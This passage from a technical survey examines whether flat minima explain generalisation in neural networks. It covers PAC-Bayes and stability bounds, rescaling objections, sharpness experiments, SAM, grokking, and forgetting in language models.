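The distance D matters as much as the trace. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) cites a similar conclusion by Neyshabur and colleagues, that flatness must be combined with another measure, such as the size of the weights. The product D²·tr(H) has the advantage that it does not change if all the weights are expressed in different units.

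The bound applies to the noisy network, not to the trained weights, and the second-order approximation has to hold over the whole range of the noise. In the example with trace 10, σ is about 0.13, so with a million parameters the noise vector would have a length of about 130, far more than the distance the weights move in training.

Giving each direction its own noise level helps with this. If the prior has standard deviation τ, a direction with curvature λ adds ½ln(1 + βτ²λ)/β to the bound. This term is zero when the curvature is zero, and for steep directions it grows as half the logarithm of the curvature, divided by β, as in the count of bits.

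### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) objects that curvature depends on how the weights represent a function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights by α > 0 and dividing its output weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. In the product model, moving from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) likewise leaves ab at 1, but it raises the sharpness from 2 to 16.06. The second derivative in a falls from 1 to 1/16, and the one in b rises from 1 to 16.

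Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily large sharpness. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can grow at the same time.

The volume of the low-loss region also fails as a measure of flatness, because it is infinite at every nontrivial minimum. In the product model, the loss is below 0.005 where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of this strip between a = 1 and a = A has area 0.2·ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

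Other changes of coordinates cause the same problem. Writing a weight as ten times a new parameter multiplies the curvature in that coordinate by 100. Weight normalisation, a common training technique, writes a weight vector as s·v/‖v‖. The length of v then has no effect on the network's output, but changing it can make the curvature with respect to v arbitrarily large or small.

These examples refute the claim that sharp minima must predict badly, but they are consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound, which is merely looser at the sharper point. If the prior is centred at zero, D²·tr(H) rises from 4 at (1, 1) to about 258 at (4, ¼), which makes the bound's extra term four times as large. Rescaling also cannot flatten a minimum indefinitely, because the trace on the hyperbola is never below 2. The *flattest* solutions may therefore still predict well.

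### Measures that survive rescaling

One reply to the rescaling objection is to make the noise proportional to each weight, so that the expected loss rises by (σ²/2)·Σw_i²H_ii. In the product model the sum is a²b² + b²a², which is 2 at every minimum. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the PAC-Bayes bound to derive a scale-invariant measure of flatness for neural networks.

Petzka and colleagues (2021) define *relative flatness*, which weights the curvature of one layer by the size of that layer's weights, and prove a generalisation bound for classification that still holds after rescaling. But Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, point out that the bound requires labels to be constant near each example and does not cover regression or label noise. With about as many examples as input dimensions d, the bound shrinks only like d^(−1/d), which is still 0.95 at d = 100.

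A third reply, by Smith and Le, uses the *Bayesian evidence*, the average likelihood of the data under the prior. According to *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020), the evidence penalises sharp minima but does not depend on the parametrisation. A change of coordinates alters the prior density and the volume around a minimum by factors that cancel. But the evidence depends on the prior, and the usual approximation to it divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which is zero in overparameterised models.

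Invariance removes one source of error, but it doesn't prove that a curvature measure predicts generalisation. Measures based on relative weight size still depend on the coordinates, because a weight's relative size changes when it is measured from a point other than zero.

### Why a large PL constant gives stability

A training method is *stable* if removing one example changes the result only slightly. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (Charles and Papailiopoulos, 2017) shows that the PL inequality implies a form of stability.

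Let f be the average loss over n examples and f₋ᵢ the average without example i. Let w minimise f and let v minimise f₋ᵢ. The loss on the omitted example is ℓᵢ = nf − (n − 1)f₋ᵢ, so

ℓᵢ(v) − ℓᵢ(w) = n[f(v) − f(w)] + (n − 1)[f₋ᵢ(w) − f₋ᵢ(v)].

Each bracket is an excess loss, so PL limits it to the squared gradient divided by 2μ. At v the gradient of f₋ᵢ is zero, which leaves ∇f(v) = ∇ℓᵢ(v)/n. Similarly, ∇f₋ᵢ(w) = −∇ℓᵢ(w)/(n − 1). If no single example's gradient is longer than G, then

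ℓᵢ(v) − ℓᵢ(w) ≤ G²/(2μn) + G²/(2μ(n − 1)) ≤ G²/(μ(n − 1)).

The bound published by Charles and Papailiopoulos is twice this value, plus a term for algorithms that stop short of a minimiser. Since v comes from training without example i, ℓᵢ(v) is a loss on new data. A larger μ therefore lowers the bound on the average difference between losses on new and training data. The argument holds for any choice of minimisers w and v. Their stronger result, which limits the change in loss on every possible input, requires the minimisers before and after the training set changes to match up. They call this assumption "extremely strict", and it generally fails when there are infinitely many minimisers.

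The existing bound under quadratic growth is 2G√(c/(μn)), assuming interpolation and losses of at most c. A small change to the argument improves the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. If v fits every example except possibly i, then f(v) = ℓᵢ(v)/n, so the distance from v to the nearest minimiser of f is at most √(2ℓᵢ(v)/(μn)). The loss on example i is zero at that minimiser, so ℓᵢ(v) ≤ G√(2ℓᵢ(v)/(μn)), and therefore ℓᵢ(v) ≤ 2G²/(μn).

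### Does stability favour sharper minima?

Raising μ does not necessarily make a minimum sharper, because μ depends on the smallest nonzero curvature, while sharpness is the largest curvature. A sharper minimum also does not necessarily improve the stability bound, because G depends on curvature too. In the product model with residual r, the squared gradient is r²(a² + b²) and μ is about a² + b². Their ratio is about r², so moving to a sharper minimum does not improve the bound.

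More generally, if each example's loss is nonnegative, at most c and smooth with constant L_max, then G² ≤ 2cL_max. The stability bound becomes

2cL_max/(μ(n − 1)),

which is a condition number divided by the number of examples, times 2c. Lowering the largest curvature tightens it as much as raising the smallest one, so the two arguments are compatible.

The PAC-Bayes and stability arguments differ more in their assumptions than in their conclusions. PAC-Bayes allows any loss landscape but needs a prior chosen before training. The stability argument needs no prior, but it requires the same μ for the full training set and every set with one example removed.

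If μ comes from the tangent kernel, the stability bound has a more basic weakness for interpolating networks: it is always too large to rule out the losses it is meant to rule out. The quantity nμ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, which is at most ‖Jᵢ‖² for every row Jᵢ of the Jacobian. The squared gradient norm of example i's loss, ½rᵢ², is rᵢ²‖Jᵢ‖². So G²/(nμ) is at least rᵢ², which is twice the loss on any training example anywhere in the region.

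In *Beyond Lipschitz*, Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about a related bound, which requires the smoothness constant to be at most nμ/4 and the training loss to be zero. They show that when both conditions hold, the expected loss on new data is already zero at the minimiser, and that without the first condition the bound is vacuous. Stability bounds are more useful when examples greatly outnumber parameters. In linear regression with a fixed number of inputs, for example, μ approaches a positive constant as n grows, provided no input is redundant.

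### A PL inequality for distributions

PAC-Bayes concerns distributions over parameters, and these have their own counterpart of the PL inequality. A distribution π satisfies a *log-Sobolev inequality* with constant C if, for every suitably smooth distribution ν,

KL(ν‖π) ≤ (C/2)·I(ν‖π),

where I is the average under ν of ‖∇ln(ν/π)‖². In a suitable geometry on distributions, I is the squared gradient of the divergence. The inequality is then PL with 1/C in place of μ, and it gives exponential convergence for gradient flow with continuous random noise.

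Chewi and Stromme (2024), in *The ballistic limit of the log-Sobolev constant equals the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant*, relate the two constants through a low-temperature limit. For a loss f and a temperature t > 0, let π_t be the distribution with density proportional to e^(−f/t), which concentrates near the minimum of f at low temperature. Let C be the log-Sobolev constant of π_t and μ the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant of f. If f is twice continuously differentiable, has a unique minimiser and satisfies a mild growth condition, then C/t tends to 1/μ as t goes to zero.

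One half of the result, that C/t is at least about 1/μ, can be explained simply. If ν is concentrated near a point x, then at low temperature KL(ν‖π_t) is about (f(x) − f*)/t and I(ν‖π_t) is about ‖∇f(x)‖²/t². The log-Sobolev inequality then implies that C/t is at least about 2(f(x) − f*)/‖∇f(x)‖², and the largest value of this ratio over all x is 1/μ.

The weaker *Poincaré inequality* says that the variance of any function g under π is at most C times the average of ‖∇g‖². For this inequality, C/t tends to the reciprocal of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the minimiser. The function x² + 3sin²x has a best PL constant of 0.1755 and a curvature of 8 at the minimum, so the two limits are 1/0.1755 ≈ 5.7 and 1/8 = 0.125. The first limit depends on the flatter region far from the minimum, while the second depends only on the curvature at the minimum.

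The theorem requires the minimiser to be unique. If the minimisers fill a convex region, π_t approaches the uniform distribution on that region, and the log-Sobolev constant does not go to zero. The theorem therefore does not cover overparameterised models with continuous families of solutions.

Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, put such inequalities to use. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound that contains the average squared loss under Q, and split it into a variance and a squared mean. A Poincaré inequality for Q limits the variance by gradients, and a separate assumption limits the squared mean to a constant K times the loss on new data. One choice of settings gives

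new-data loss ≤ 2·(training loss) + 2K(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n + (c/K)·(average squared gradient),

where c is the Poincaré constant of Q, equal to σ² for Gaussian noise. At a flat minimum the gradients stay small under noise. The complexity term shrinks like 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n. However, the last term averages over new data, so it cannot be computed from the training set. A second version uses training gradients but needs further assumptions.

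For a posterior Q proportional to the prior P times e^(−γf), where f is the training loss, a log-Sobolev inequality also bounds the complexity term. If P satisfies the inequality with constant C, then KL(Q‖P) is at most γ²C/2 times the average of ‖∇f‖² under Q. Flatness then reduces both the effect of noise and the bound on the KL divergence from the prior.

Haddouche and colleagues measured K while training small convolutional networks on two image datasets, and it fell from about 0.55 to 0.45. This supports the assumption about K, but the experiment did not test how tight the bound is.

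### When the flattest solutions are right, and when they memorise

In some problems, such as low-rank matrix recovery, minimising the trace provably finds the right answer. Consider the version with squared errors, where the matrix is written as UVᵀ instead of UUᵀ. With Gaussian measurements, the trace at an exact fit is on average proportional to ‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F². For a given matrix, the smallest possible value of this sum is twice the sum of the matrix's singular values, just as a² + b² is at least 2|ab|. The flattest fit is therefore close to the one with the smallest sum of singular values, and minimising that sum is a standard way to recover a low-rank matrix. Ding and colleagues (2024) proved that minimising the trace selects the true matrix, as Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) recount in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*.

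Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed that the flattest solutions can also fail completely to generalise. In their example, each input is a vector of d entries, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of those entries. The model is a two-layer ReLU network with biases.

The network can memorise the training set if it has a hidden unit with weights xᵢ and bias −(d − 1) for each training input xᵢ. This unit outputs 1 on xᵢ and 0 on every other possible input x, because xᵢ·x is at most d − 2 for those inputs. With suitable output weights, the network fits every training example but outputs 0 on all other inputs.

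The trace of the Hessian does not distinguish the memorising network from one that labels every input correctly, because both can attain the smallest trace possible for an exact fit. At an interpolating solution, the trace is the average over examples of the squared gradient of the network's output. For each example, an active unit with activation s and output weight a contributes s² + a²(d + 1), which is at least 2√(d + 1)·|as|. The products as must add up to a label of ±1, so the trace is at least 2√(d + 1). The memorising network reaches this minimum after its units are rescaled. So does a network that labels every input correctly using four units, one for each combination of signs of the two relevant entries.

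### Multi-index models

Vardhan and colleagues look for conditions that exclude such failures. They study two-layer networks on data from a *multi-index model*, in which the label depends on only a few directions of the input. There are n Gaussian inputs in d = n dimensions, and the networks have at least as many hidden units as examples. To remove the effect of rescaling, they measure each network by the lowest trace that rescaling its units can achieve. For ReLU units with hidden weight vectors of length 1, this trace is of order √d·Σ|a_j|, where the a_j are the output weights.

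If the hidden weights are nearly orthogonal to the relevant directions, the hidden units carry almost no information about the labels. Fitting the labels then requires large output weights. These raise the trace to about √n times the lowest possible order for ReLU units and n^(2/3) times for quadratic ones, a difference that rescaling cannot remove.

The result also limits what a flatness bound can prove. For ReLU units with n = d = 10,000, the lowest trace is of order 100, but some networks with a trace of order 10,000 predict badly. Any bound that covers all interpolating solutions up to that level must therefore be vacuous.

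When the target is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input, the flattest interpolating networks provably predict well if label noise and approximation error are very low. The standard deviation of the noise must shrink faster than 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden units and n is the number of examples. With 20,000 units and 10,000 examples, 1/√(mn) is roughly 0.00007. In experiments with a single relevant direction, the flattest solutions predicted well for leaky ReLU and quadratic units but not for ReLU.

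Vardhan and colleagues attribute the earlier counterexample to its discrete inputs and say that their results extend to networks with biases. But memorisation also works on Gaussian inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, xᵢ·xᵢ is about 1,000, while xᵢ·x for another input x is rarely outside ±150, so a ReLU unit with weights xᵢ and bias −500 responds only to xᵢ. The previous calculation still applies, and shows that no exact fit has a lower trace than a network of such units. This network outputs 0 on almost all new inputs.

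The theorems avoid this contradiction only because they hold with high probability for a single network, not for all networks at once. Vardhan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because the weights of trained networks, like those of the memorising network, depend on the training data.

### Generalisation at the edge of stability

With a large constant step size, SGD may never settle at one minimum. Tuci and colleagues therefore bound the worst generalisation gap over the *attractor*, the set that SGD keeps moving through in the long run. Their bound grows with the square root of the attractor's *sharpness dimension* divided by n.

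Each direction contributes ln|1 − ηh|, where h is its curvature and η is the step size. The dimension is the number of these logarithms that can be added, from largest to smallest, before the total becomes negative, including the fraction of the last one that brings the total to zero. The full definition takes the largest value over the attractor and averages over batches. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 21 gives a logarithm of 0.095 and a curvature of 1 gives −0.105, so one direction of the first kind and twenty of the second give a dimension of 1 + 0.095/0.105 ≈ 1.9.

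Lower curvature makes this measure worse. If the twenty curvatures are 0.1 instead of 1, their logarithms are only −0.01, and the dimension rises to about 10.5. A direction of zero curvature has logarithm zero, so it never lowers the total and adds one to the dimension. With a million parameters, 50,000 examples and 950,000 directions of zero curvature, the dimension is at least 950,000, and the bound is vacuous. Weight decay can avoid this by adding positive curvature in those directions.

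The theorem also assumes a bounded loss and a compact attractor, and its bound includes a term for how much information the attractor carries about the training data. Even so, in GPT-2 experiments, dimension estimates tracked the gap in loss more consistently than sharpness did.

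## What do experiments show about flatness and generalisation?

Theory leaves open whether flatter networks predict better in practice. Experiments on this address three separate questions:

- Does flatness correlate with test performance? Researchers compare the sharpness and test error of many trained networks.
- Does making a network flatter improve it? Researchers change the flatness deliberately and see what happens to test accuracy.
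- Do SAM's gains come from flatness? Researchers have to measure curvature alongside the gains.

### Large batches and sharp minima

In 2016, Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images or speech with batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was high either way, but large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. They measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in the loss they could find by changing each weight w_i by up to 0.001(|w_i| + 1). Sharpness was 9 to 223 times as high after large-batch training.

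The rise in sharpness was not closely related to the drop in accuracy. For a network trained on handwritten digits, large batches raised sharpness 167-fold but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. For one of the CIFAR-100 networks, they raised sharpness only 9-fold but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Data augmentation and adversarial training reduced the drop in accuracy, but training still led to relatively sharp minima.

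Batch size affects the number of updates as well as sharpness. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 5,000 images gives about a twentieth as many updates per epoch as a batch of 256. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that attributed the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) points out that small-batch training also ended farther from the starting weights.

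Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared many possible predictors of generalisation on a large set of small image classifiers trained with varied settings. Some versions of sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation in that study, but the standard ones did not, according to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023). Dziugaite and colleagues objected that the 2020 study's protocol could hide cases where a measure fails.

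### Adaptive sharpness in modern networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the correlation holds for larger, more modern networks. They mostly used *adaptive sharpness*, which scales each perturbation to the weight's size. The worst-case version is the largest rise in the loss when each weight can change by at most a fraction ρ of its size. The average-case version is the average rise under random changes of that relative size. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes neither measure, so the rescaling objection does not apply.

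Because cross-entropy also flattens as a network's outputs grow, they repeated the measurements after dividing each example's outputs by their standard deviation across classes.

They then computed rank correlations between sharpness and test error. Each correlation is the share of pairs of networks in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. The flat minima hypothesis predicts positive values. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across all the measures and radii they tested. "Shifted" data differ systematically from the training data, for example sketches instead of photographs.

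| Networks | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | −0.55 to 0.46 | −0.60 to 0.44 |
| Vision transformers pretrained on a larger image set, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.49 to −0.02 | −0.53 to 0.11 |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image–text model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.21 to 0.20 | −0.67 to 0.26 |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, a sentence-pair task | −0.37 to 0.05 | −0.58 to 0.24 |
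| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.53 to 0.30 | −0.62 to 0.24 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 to −0.04 | −0.63 to 0.08 |

The best result for the hypothesis is in the first row. Average-case sharpness with normalised outputs had correlations of 0.42 to 0.46 with ordinary test error, so it ranked about 72% of pairs correctly. But the same measure had correlations of −0.25 to −0.11 in the second row, which covers a similar set of networks, so it is not a reliable predictor.

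Andriushchenko and colleagues also looked for a weaker pattern, in which the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too, but they did not find it consistently. Using the generalisation gap instead of test error made little difference.

### Learning rate as a confounder

The sign of the correlation varies partly because sharpness is related to the learning rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained at higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially when compared with networks that used the same data augmentation. Higher learning rates can also help ResNets generalise when they are trained from scratch. Sharpness and test error were therefore strongly correlated among ResNets with the same augmentation settings. Across all the ResNets, the correlation for one version of worst-case sharpness was 0.30 when outputs were normalised and −0.36 when they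 were not.

For CLIP, a high learning rate had the opposite effect. The fine-tuned networks tended to be flatter but did worse on shifted data. CLIP was trained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and its original features work well on unusual images. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate changes these features more.

The BERT models avoid this confounder because they differ only in their random seed. Their error on one set of sentences designed to expose reliance on shortcuts ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between this error and sharpness was only −0.24 to −0.09 for worst-case sharpness and −0.58 to −0.16 for average-case sharpness, so if anything the sharper models had lower error.

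The right measure may also depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse a linear model whose coefficients β_i are products of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness reduces to the sum of the |β_i|, and worst-case sharpness to the largest |β_i|. A solution with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is then flatter than one with (½, ½, ½, ½) by average-case sharpness, but sharper by worst-case sharpness. If the true coefficients are mostly zero, average-case sharpness is the better guide, but for realistic data nobody knows in advance which to use.

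### Training networks to be sharp

Correlations cannot show whether flatness itself matters, so Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) changed it directly in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They studied *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but does poorly on new data until, much later, its test accuracy suddenly rises. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, their measure of relative flatness, which is low for flat solutions, fell sharply at about the time test accuracy rose.

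They then trained other networks with a reward for high values, which pushes training towards sharp solutions. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but validation accuracy fell:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | With reward for sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 (movie reviews) | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

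When Han and colleagues removed the reward halfway through the CIFAR-10 run, validation accuracy recovered to about 78%, and the measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

The experiments do not support such a strong conclusion. When the reward was removed, the learning rate was also raised tenfold and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, was added. Either change could have contributed to the recovery. The reward also encourages large weights and uncertain predictions, so it may do harm in ways unrelated to sharpness.

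Han and colleagues' additional runs include sharp networks that generalised nearly as well as usual. With a reward one-tenth as strong, the sharpness measure stayed high but validation accuracy was only slightly below the baseline. With a tighter limit on the size of the weights, the measure was again high and accuracy was about 75%. They also note that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation, although discouraging them hurts it.

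### Flat networks that do not generalise

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tried the opposite intervention, using SAM to make networks flatter. Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The runs used weight decay, SAM, both, or neither, with five random seeds and nine SAM radii. A run counted as generalising once accuracy exceeded 99% on both the training pairs and the remaining pairs.

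None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, and neither did any of the 20 runs without SAM or weight decay. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 198 generalised. The table gives averages for the one-layer network on addition modulo 113, with a SAM radius of 0.5.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Final accuracy on new pairs | Sharpness | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
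| Neither | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.3 | 1,560 |

The networks trained with SAM alone were the flattest by both measures but did not generalise, so low curvature is not sufficient for generalisation. It also does not seem necessary, because the networks trained with both methods were the sharpest and reached 100%. Han and colleagues could still see a link because weight decay alone lowered the relative flatness measure, as their account predicts, although it raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue (first two rows).

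On average, the networks trained with SAM alone got 28% to 45% of new sums right, compared with about 1% for random guessing, so "did not generalise" is a slight exaggeration. But SAM gave at most a modest improvement, because most of these figures are close to those for networks trained with neither SAM nor weight decay.

A more serious limitation is that, without weight decay, some of the extreme flatness under SAM may come from growing outputs. Harwani's third measure, sharpness divided by the squared length of the weight vector, does not correct for this growth either. A measure with normalised outputs, like the one Andriushchenko and colleagues used, would be a better test.

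### Is relative flatness invariant?

Han and colleagues defend their measure on the grounds that rescaling the weights does not affect it. Harwani objects that it changes with a network's confidence, even if the classifier stays the same. For cross-entropy, the quantity they compute is

‖W‖² · average of (1 − ‖p‖²)‖φ‖²,

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the vector of features that enters this layer, and p is the vector of predicted class probabilities.

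Doubling W and halving φ changes neither the probabilities nor the measure. Doubling W alone keeps every predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, the same (ignoring biases), but moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Suppose there are two classes and their outputs differ by 5 on every example. Doubling W then increases ‖W‖² fourfold but reduces 1 − ‖p‖² by a factor of about 146, so the measure falls by a factor of about 37.

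Harwani's objection is therefore correct for accuracy, which the grokking experiments track, although the two networks are not the same function because their probabilities differ. Han and colleagues prove a similar result, that their measure goes to zero as the last layer's weights grow, if the features of each class have collapsed to a single point and these points are arranged symmetrically. But the objection applies equally to the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which Harwani considers more accurate.

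The formula is also less invariant than Han and colleagues claim, because rescaling a single hidden unit can change its value. For example, if two hidden units each have feature value 1 and an outgoing weight vector of length 1, then ‖W‖²‖φ‖² is 4. Dividing the first feature by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises ‖W‖²‖φ‖² to about 102.

### Do SAM's gains come from flatness?

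SAM did help in Harwani's experiments when combined with weight decay. In the best case, the one-layer network learned addition modulo 97 in about 2,800 epochs, compared with 11,200 for weight decay alone. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so this fourfold reduction in epochs roughly halves the computation. For the two-layer networks, SAM halved the number of epochs at most, so it barely reduced the computation.

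The flatness of the final networks does not explain this speedup. In the one-layer networks, where SAM helped most, adding it to weight decay usually led to sharper solutions. In the two-layer networks, it led to much flatter ones but helped less. Curvature earlier in training could still matter, since these figures are only for the end of each run.

Harwani's explanation is that SAM makes memorising solutions unstable. In the approximation used, SAM replaces a curvature λ with an effective curvature λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with the radius. With a step size of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this lowers the stability limit on sharpness from 20 to about 12.4. A memorising solution with sharpness 15 would then be stable under gradient descent but not under SAM.

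The argument is incomplete because it leaves out whether the solution that generalises is stable. Harwani's example uses the memorising and rule-computing networks from the previous section, which have the same Hessian trace. In the memorising network, the trace is spread equally over n eigenvalues, one for each example. In the rule-computing network, which generalises, examples share units, so the trace is concentrated in fewer eigenvalues. With 1,000 examples, 20 input dimensions and Harwani's scale parameter equal to 1, the sharpness is 0.022 for the memorising network and about 1 for the rule-computing network. At equal scale, anything that destabilises the memorising network therefore also destabilises the rule-computing network.

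Harwani cites other work that also questions whether flatness explains SAM's success. Kaur and colleagues found that SAM can lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue without improving generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that SAM favours solutions with a small sum of absolute values in a simple linear model built from products of weights, which is a different reason it might help.

### Flatness in language models

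Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide more direct evidence that SAM can help through flatness, but for a different kind of benefit. They asked how well a language model keeps its original abilities when later training or compression changes its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and the pretraining loss has a small gradient and Hessian H, the loss rises by approximately

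½ΔᵀHΔ.

Forgetting depends on how far the parameters move and on the curvature in that direction. Lower curvature should therefore reduce forgetting, whether or not it improves the original model.

One set of experiments compared SAM with AdamW for pretraining models with 20 to 150 million parameters. SAM's pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or worse. But fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on computer code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM, compared with 0.5 with AdamW, at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM also reduced the damage from rounding weights to 4 bits, by 42% after 24 billion training tokens and by a factor of two to three after much longer training.

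When Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, SAM led to less forgetting. They matched the loss because longer pretraining can make models more fragile, so SAM might have helped simply by slowing training. Curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights was also consistently lower with SAM. Lower curvature is therefore a plausible explanation for the gains, but the quadratic formula does not account for their exact size. It usually overestimated the rise in the loss, especially after long pretraining with AdamW.

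In a larger test, they applied SAM only during the last 50 billion tokens of training a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B. Its average benchmark score before fine-tuning was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the standard method. With SAM, the drop in score after fine-tuning was 22% to 35% smaller on three datasets, two for mathematics and one for following instructions, but no smaller on a fourth, about music. The drop from 4-bit rounding was 40% smaller.

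Higher peak learning rates in pretraining also reduced forgetting and curvature along the fine-tuning direction, even when they made the model worse before fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of pretraining gave the least forgetting, while lowering it over the last 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates the sharpness of saved checkpoints from five language models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions change. Sharpness rose during pretraining, which the paper attributes to the falling learning rate. In SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning changed the internal representations by about the same amount for every checkpoint saved before the learning rate began to fall, and by much more for later checkpoints.
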